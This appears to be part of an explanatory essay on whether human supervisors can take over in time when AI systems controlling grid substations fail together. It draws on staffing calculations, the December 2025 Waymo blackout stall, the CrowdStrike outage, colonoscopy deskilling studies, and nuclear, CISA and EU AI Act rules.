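Tests of the takeover also go out of date sooner than at a nuclear plant, where a crew test remains relevant until somebody changes the design, the procedures or the staffing. The regulators warn that some AI systems change as they receive new data, so earlier confirmation of their performance can quickly become obsolete. An owner who updates the system every month could hardly repeat a full crew test each time. It would be more practical to freeze the version that crews have tested against, or to build the test around the worst commands that the output limits allow, since those stay the same when the AI changes. The test should include plausible wrong commands as well as blank screens.

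### One supervisor and 20 failures

Suppose the supervisor needs six minutes to take over one substation after the alarm, and each transformer reaches its limit 25 minutes after the alarm. If one AI system fails, the supervisor finishes with 19 minutes to spare. If a defect affects all 20 systems at once, the supervisor needs 120 minutes to take over every substation. The supervisor takes over only four in time, and the other 16 transformers exceed their limits.

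| Supervisors on duty | Minutes to take over all 20 substations | Substations taken over within 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 4 |
| 2 | 60 | 8 |
| 4 | 30 | 16 |
| 5 | 24 | 20 |

Five supervisors are enough only if none of them makes a mistake that takes more than a minute to correct. If the plan allows each supervisor four minutes to correct one error, each can cover three substations, so the company needs seven people on duty.

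From its own records, the company would probably conclude that one supervisor is enough. If each AI system fails independently once every 1,000 hours, the supervisor deals with a failure about every two days. The chance that another failure begins during a six-minute takeover is about one in 500, so two failures would overlap only about once in three years. The company could run the grid this way for years without learning anything about a shared failure.

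A reactor normally has its own control room crew, so if the same defect affected several plants, each would have a crew to respond. Much of the saving from AI control comes from having fewer people per system, which removes the people who would be needed if all the systems failed together.

Something similar happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of the city. Waymo's robotaxis can treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at the same time that a backlog formed, and slow responses added to the congestion.

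The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Stopping is usually safe for a robotaxi that can't handle a situation, but it is much less safe when hundreds stop on the same streets.

Waymo (2026) reported two months later that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. If staffing was similar in December and every assistant had worked on the blackout, each would have had about 21 stalled cars to handle. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, who blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software. The staffing figures are consistent with his view, although better software could also have reduced the number of requests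 for help. Part of Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

The order of the work mattered too. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so one might have to be moved before another could be freed. Five supervisors dividing 20 substations among themselves would face the same problem, because each supervisor's changes would affect the others' lines.

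Outsiders usually can't tell how much spare capacity a company's remote assistants have, because they don't know how often the assistants have to intervene. Seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed this frequency, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The outage of July 19, 2024 was far larger, though it involved ordinary security software rather than an AI system. CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its software, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But many of the others crashed at every restart before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start these machines in a special mode and delete the file,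 and often had to find a recovery key for the encrypted disk first.

At ten minutes each, repairing 8.5 million computers would take about 1.4 million hours, or roughly 700 years of full-time work for one person. Thousands of organizations worked in parallel, and CrowdStrike reported that more than 97 percent of its Windows sensors were running again by July 25. Manual recovery worked, but it took days, which was slow for an airline with cancelled flights and would be too late for a transformer with 25 minutes left.

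### Whether people lose the skill

Even a prompt takeover fails if the supervisor no longer knows how to run the substation. The best-known evidence that AI can erode skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the screen as a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

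*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results for the 19 doctors, all of them experienced. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent, in examinations they did without it. The decline of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

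But the examinations were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the patients may have differed, or something else may have changed over those few months. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

A Norwegian trial with a different design found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used an AI aid, and measured how often a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

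| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The aid helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results after its removal differed significantly from those before. The trial was large enough to limit how much the experienced doctors' results could plausibly have worsened. Their odds of finding a growth afterwards were between 0.76 and 1.12 times the earlier odds, with 95 percent confidence. This range excludes the Polish study's estimate of 0.69, although the two studies counted different growths.

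Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after people stop using AI. Their trial had weaknesses, however. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and their skills may have been improving anyway as they gained experience.

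The Polish situation is more relevant to a takeover. A supervisor who relies on an AI system has to work without it within minutes of its failure, so a skill that returns over the next hundred cases returns too late. The Polish doctors still did every examination themselves, however, and the AI only helped them notice growths. A grid supervisor whose AI does all the switching gets much less practice, so the loss of skill could well be larger, though neither study measured a comparable case.

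The company can keep the supervisor in practice by running some substations by hand on a schedule. This also shows whether the manual controls work, but the company loses the benefit of the AI system during those hours.

### What official documents ask for

The three nuclear regulators cover most of the difficulties of taking over from a failed AI system, including that people have less time to respond as AI becomes more autonomous. They warn that AI systems installed at several reactor sites could suffer a common-cause failure. They also recommend training people to identify AI failures, intervene and later restore the AI. However, their paper isn't a requirement or formal guidance, and they don't explain how an owner should compare the time available with the time a person needs to take over.

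In 2023 the NRC began a study of whether its existing rules could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute did the work and found possible gaps in 71 regulatory guides, according to Nuclear Engineering International. One category, which the institute called "implied manual actions", covers passages that assume a person will perform a task that an AI system might now do. Most of the regulations themselves require only that somebody or something complete the action.

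This wording matters for credited manual actions. If an AI system took over the operator's task of backing up a digital protection system, one computer system would be backing up another, and the plant's owner would have to show that the two were unlikely to fail together.

The study left open whether AI systems should include switches for handing control to operators, and whether training should cover only the controls that people normally operate. Training limited to those controls would leave operators unprepared for the ones they would need if the AI failed.

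The NRC hasn't yet turned these findings into rules on takeover. Dennis (2025) told an NRC meeting, in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, that the study had recommended guidance on topics including fail-safe design. The agency's working group preferred to write guidance for particular uses, and ranked new regulations among its least favoured options. On a page updated in November 2026, the NRC describes its framework as "generally sufficient", but says some areas may need clarification.

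In its guidance, CISA asks owners to make sure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and to set performance and safety thresholds for doing so. It also advises them to limit AI's active control of equipment without human involvement, and says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The guidance is voluntary and sets no standard for how quickly a person must be able to respond.

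The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in the supply of electricity, which could cover the AI systems in the substation example. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output, and stop them in a safe state. It doesn't require a test showing that people can do this in time, and a stop button is of limited use on a grid with no safe state to stop in.

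The duty doesn't apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives December 2, 2027 as the new starting date for the group of uses that includes electricity supply. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms that date and says the high-risk rules as a whole start in 2027 or 2028. The law that changed the date took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley, another law firm.

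### People, simple protection, or both

The best argument for a human backup is that a person can respond to a situation no designer foresaw. A supervisor can telephone a substation, learn that a sensor has failed and ignore its readings. When every available action harms someone, a supervisor can weigh a hospital's power supply against damage to a transformer. But a company that relies on supervisors alone needs enough of them to handle the shared failure, which in the example means seven people instead of one.

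Conventional automatic protection is much faster than human operators. A protective relay disconnects equipment when a current exceeds a fixed limit, often within a fraction of a second, and relays at 20 substations can act at the same moment. The three regulators argue that using the simplest possible technology alongside AI may often be an effective way to keep unknown AI failures from causing harm. Engineers can analyse how such a simple device fails, but the regulators say no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component.

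A relay can act only on the conditions its designers chose. It disconnects its own transformer to protect it, even if that overloads the next one. If the AI system has overloaded 20 transformers, relays that correctly disconnect all 20 would save the equipment but could black out the region.

A company can reduce this risk by combining the two. An output limiter slows the AI system down, relays handle anything too fast for a person, and a conventional controller at each substation can keep the voltage steady using fixed rules, though less efficiently than the AI. The supervisor needs one command that switches all 20 substations to these controllers at once. If that takes six minutes and three substations still need individual attention, the supervisor finishes in 24 minutes instead of 120. If four needed it, the work would take 30 minutes, and one transformer would exceed its limit.

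The supervisor has to recognize early that the failure is shared, because dealing with even two substations separately first would take 12 of the 25 minutes. A simple rule could help the supervisor decide: if a second substation fails during the first takeover, all of them are switched. Independent failures would trigger this rule only about once in three years, so unnecessary switching would be rare.

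The limiters and conventional controllers need the same scrutiny as the AI. If all 20 substations use the same model of limiter, one defect could remove the limit everywhere, and the supervisor would lose the 25 minutes the plan depends on. Testers can check a device that only compares a rate with a fixed number far more thoroughly than an AI system. But at Limerick, the NRC staff rejected the owner's claim that its interface modules were simple, so a company would have to show by analysis and testing that its limiter is simple.
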